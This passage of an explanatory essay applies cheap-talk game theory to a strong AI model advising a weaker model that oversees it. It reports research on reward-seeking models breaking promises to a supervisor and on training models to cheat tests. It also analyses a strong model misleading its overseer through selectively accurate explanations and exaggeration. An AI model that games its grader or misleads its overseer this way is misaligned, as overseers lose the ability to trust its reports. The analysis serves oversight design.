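The language models in the benchmark had no chance to learn from the receiver's responses. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) instead simulated two simple reinforcement-learning programs that learned over hundreds of thousands of rounds, one which messages to send and the other how to respond. They ran 1,000 simulations with six possible states at each of 101 levels of bias.

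Most pairs settled very close to an equilibrium. Their messages were about as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium, except when the bias was small enough to allow complete honesty. They dropped to the second-best level when the adviser was almost indifferent between the two equilibria. This gives some support for expecting informative advice from a mildly biased adviser, even though neither program started with a language or any knowledge of the theory.

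Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reached a different result when only the adviser learned. Their receiver always knows the adviser's current policy and responds to it as well as possible. They prove that the adviser's policy never settles into an equilibrium if the bias is above a small threshold.

In their simulations, the adviser sends one message for all the highest states. For lower states, its messages nearly reveal the state, but their meanings keep changing. The adviser learns to get a higher action by sending the message for the state above, so each message gradually comes to stand for lower states. Eventually the adviser almost never sends the lowest message, except in random experiments. The receiver then treats that message as uninformative and responds with an action near the middle, which makes the message attractive to the adviser in middle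 states, and the cycle continues. Both sides still do better on average than in the best equilibrium.

The two studies differ in how they handle experimentation as well as in who learns. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation fade to zero, while Calvano and colleagues kept a little, which may be part of why only one of the languages settled.

A weak model with fixed weights doesn't adapt to its adviser, unlike the receiver that Calvano and colleagues assume. They conjecture that a receiver that adapts more slowly than the adviser would learn less, and that communication could even collapse. Suppose the strong model adds 0.12 to every request, and the weak model has learned to subtract 0.12. If further training teaches the strong model to add 0.24 instead, every grant will be 0.12 too large, the same error that the original exaggeration would have caused without any correction. A developer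 should therefore measure the strong model's exaggeration again after each round of training.

Learning can also produce exaggeration when the two sides want the same thing. Because the adviser sometimes experiments with random messages, the receiver gives each message a little less weight and chooses actions closer to the middle. The adviser then learns to compensate by making more extreme statements. This effect was small in the simulations without bias, where communication still achieved at least 98 percent of the possible gain.

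### Where a bias could come from

Training may itself bias a model toward whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that aims for a high score is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

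One experiment compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The later version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The version with more training was therefore much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the behavior the grader supposedly rewarded from 33 to 86 percentage points.

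These results don't show how models behave after safety training, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may recognize such a test and adjust its behavior. But the results do suggest that b need not be fixed, since the same model may be honest in one setting and misleading in another, depending on what it believes the grader rewards.

That matters if the strong model's grade depends partly on the weak model's verdict. A strong model that seeks reward would then be like the adviser that wants every item accepted, and its recommendation on any single item would give the weak model no information. Developers can reduce this problem by basing rewards on later outcomes or independent checks instead of the weak model's approval.

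### When listening makes the receiver worse off

Under Good's theorem, free information can't hurt a single decision-maker on average if they understand how the information arose and nobody else acts differently because they have it. A weak model may fail the first condition in several ways.

The weak model may believe the strong model's advice too readily. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) defines credulity as giving a sender's messages too much weight despite knowing about its incentives, and cites work by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani from 2007. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people made this mistake and others in which they discounted messages too heavily.

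Credulity can help when the adviser's bias is small, because a receiver that grants whatever the adviser requests has in effect delegated the decision, and delegation then works better than talk. In the computing-budget example, the bias b must exceed about 0.33 before credulity does worse than ignoring the advice. If the adviser is an enemy, however, the credulous receiver loses seven times as much as it would by ignoring the advice.

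Believing advice too readily can also do harm when the adviser's only goal is to get its work accepted. When 20 percent of the work is faulty, a listener that believes an adviser that calls everything good scores −1.2 per item, whereas one that rejects everything scores zero.

The receiver can also be wrong about the adviser's strategy without being gullible. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the work is faulty, and the adviser flags 80 percent of faulty items and 10 percent of good ones. The receiver rejects flagged items and earns 0.755. If the adviser stops flagging faulty items but still flags 10 percent of good ones, a receiver that keeps following the flags earns 0.855 − 0.5 = 0.355, less than the 0.45 it would earn by ignoring them.

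### Accurate explanations that mislead

A weak model may also need the strong model to explain what the evidence means. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) studies a receiver that can understand only the parts of a message that are explained to it. The explanations are always accurate, but the sender, or someone on its side, chooses which parts to explain.

Suppose 15 percent of the work is faulty. Accepting everything would earn 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 per item, so the weak model rejects by default. Each item comes with the results of two tests. Good work passes both, while faulty work fails exactly one and is equally likely to fail either. The weak model doesn't understand the tests, so the strong model explains one of them: good work always passes it, and faulty work passes it only half the time.

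Every item passes at least one test, so the strong model can always explain one that the item has passed. The weak model then calculates the probability of a fault as

0.075 / (0.85 + 0.075) ≈ 8.1 percent.

This estimate is below the 9.1 percent threshold, so the weak model accepts the item. It accepts every item this way and earns −0.65, although the strong model has told it nothing false. The true probability of a fault is still 15 percent, because the strong model chose the test after seeing the results.

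The same calculation would be correct if the weak model chose at random which test to have explained. Half of the faulty items would then fail the chosen test, and the weak model would earn 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 per item. If it understood both tests, it would catch every fault and earn 0.85.

In the simplest version that Eliaz and colleagues consider, the receiver earns 1 for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. With two-part messages, the sender can get everything accepted as long as at least a third of it deserves acceptance. The required share falls quickly toward zero as the number of parts grows. The sender doesn't have to commit to a strategy, because it has no reason to deviate when the receiver always accepts.

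Long technical reports are therefore particularly risky for a weak model that relies on the strong one to interpret them. The developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which measurements count and what they mean, or by getting the explanation from a source that hasn't seen the results.

### How hard it is to work out what messages mean

A receiver that knows the adviser's strategy can interpret a message with Bayes' rule, which takes only simple arithmetic. Working out the strategy from the two sides' incentives can be much harder. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) study games with finite numbers of states and actions. Finding one equilibrium is trivial because babbling is always an equilibrium, but they prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does. Most computer scientists doubt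 that any method can solve an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

Finding the best equilibrium for the adviser is also hard, even approximately. If the adviser can commit to a policy that the receiver knows, as in Bayesian persuasion, standard optimization methods find its best policy efficiently. Without commitment, each message the adviser sends must also be its best choice in that state, and it can't change the receiver's beliefs by switching to a new message the receiver can't interpret. Babichenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty to these two restrictions combined.

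Fast methods can find the adviser's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions, when the number of states is small and fixed, or when the adviser's payoff doesn't depend on the state. The accept-or-reject example has only two actions, so these methods cover it, and the computing-budget example has an exact formula.

The hardness results concern the worst case, and they limit strong models as well as weak ones. In a complicated game, both models may be unable to find the best equilibrium, so there is little reason to expect them to play it. Measuring what a strong model's messages have meant in cases with known answers is probably more practical for a developer than deriving their meaning from the model's supposed incentives. These measurements are a reliable guide to cases nobody can check only if the strong model behaves the same way in those cases.

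### When an opponent knows about the adviser

Perfectly honest advice, correctly understood, can still leave the receiver worse off if someone else responds to it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an informed AI that advises a defender facing an attacker.

In one of their games, the defender may guess which of two equally likely states is true or decline to guess. A wrong guess loses 10. The attacker chooses between two moves, L and R, at the same time. The defender's payoffs are:

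| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2 | 4 |
| No guess | 1 | 3 |

The attacker earns 1 if it plays L against a correct guess or R against no guess, and nothing otherwise. Without advice, the defender declines to guess, the attacker plays R, and the defender earns 3. Now suppose an AI that shares the defender's aims can privately tell the defender the state. The defender will guess correctly whatever the attacker does, so the attacker switches to L and the defender earns only 2. The attacker never sees the advice, but knowing that the AI is there is enough to make it switch.

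The loss can be much larger when the advice is public. In a second game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none. Without information, the attacker chooses a minor attack and the defender earns 2. An AI that can prove the defender is strong will do so, because the attacker then doesn't attack and the defender earns 3. But the attacker now infers from silence that the defender is weak, as in unraveling, and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender earns −3.5 on average, but would earn 2 if the AI could commit to saying nothing.

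Mattsson and colleagues also show that public advice may not help. Two players look for a treasure in one of two places and split it if they choose the same place. A player earns 0.5 on average if neither knows the location, 0.75 if only that player knows it, and 0.5 if both do. In some games, advice can help more if the AI reveals only the facts that the defender can use and the attacker can't. A developer should therefore consider who else can read a strong model's advice, and who knows that the weak model gets it.

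### Models that follow wrong advice

Current models often follow advice that they should reject. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), misleading suggestions made every tested model worse at probability problems. One version of the test resembles a weak model reading a strong one's mistakes, because the suggestion for each problem was a wrong answer from the model with the best overall record among those that got the problem wrong.

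Bad advice can mislead a model that already has all the facts it needs. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested whether models could find a target on a map. Correct directions helped all three models when they could see only their immediate surroundings. With the full map, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini found more targets by themselves, but misleading directions still made them fail more often. GPT-4.1-mini was also the receiver that spent far too much on checks in MixTalk. The third model, Gemini, usually stopped before making a usable move with the full map, so its failures there are harder to interpret.

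Models differ widely in how easily others can sway them. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but less than 1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found that persuasion had large effects in some pairs of models and none in many others. A developer therefore has to test the pair it plans to use.

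A more capable receiver can be more vulnerable to some kinds of persuasion. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested receiving models against three other models that argued for a wrong answer. Appeals to credibility or logic further worsened the judgment of a receiver with 14 billion parameters, but not that of one with 7 billion. Perhaps a model has to understand an argument before the argument can mislead it, but two models from the same family are too few to establish a trend.

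Resistance to bad advice is only half of what a developer needs to measure, since a model that never changes its mind gains nothing from good advice. Suppose a weak model answers 80 percent of questions correctly by itself. It gives up a correct answer 45 percent of the time when the advice is wrong, and corrects a wrong answer 60 percent of the time when the advice is right. If the adviser is right with probability a on every question, advice raises accuracy when

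0.2 × 0.6 × a > 0.8 × 0.45 × (1 − a),

so the adviser has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. If the weak model gave up only 1 percent of its correct answers and still accepted 60 percent of good corrections, about 6 percent would be enough. In practice, a model that is harder to mislead may also be harder to correct, as with judges of debates who stick to their first answer.

The order of events seems to matter too. *Position Matters More Than Channel* cites work by Ping and colleagues, who found that invented sources made models more likely to give in when they appeared alongside the question, but less likely when they appeared after the model's answer. The weak model should therefore probably record its own answer before it reads the strong model's advice. If the advice disagrees with that answer, the developer can require a check before the weak model changes it. This check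 won't catch a strong model that waits for a question the weak model gets wrong by itself and then agrees with the wrong answer.
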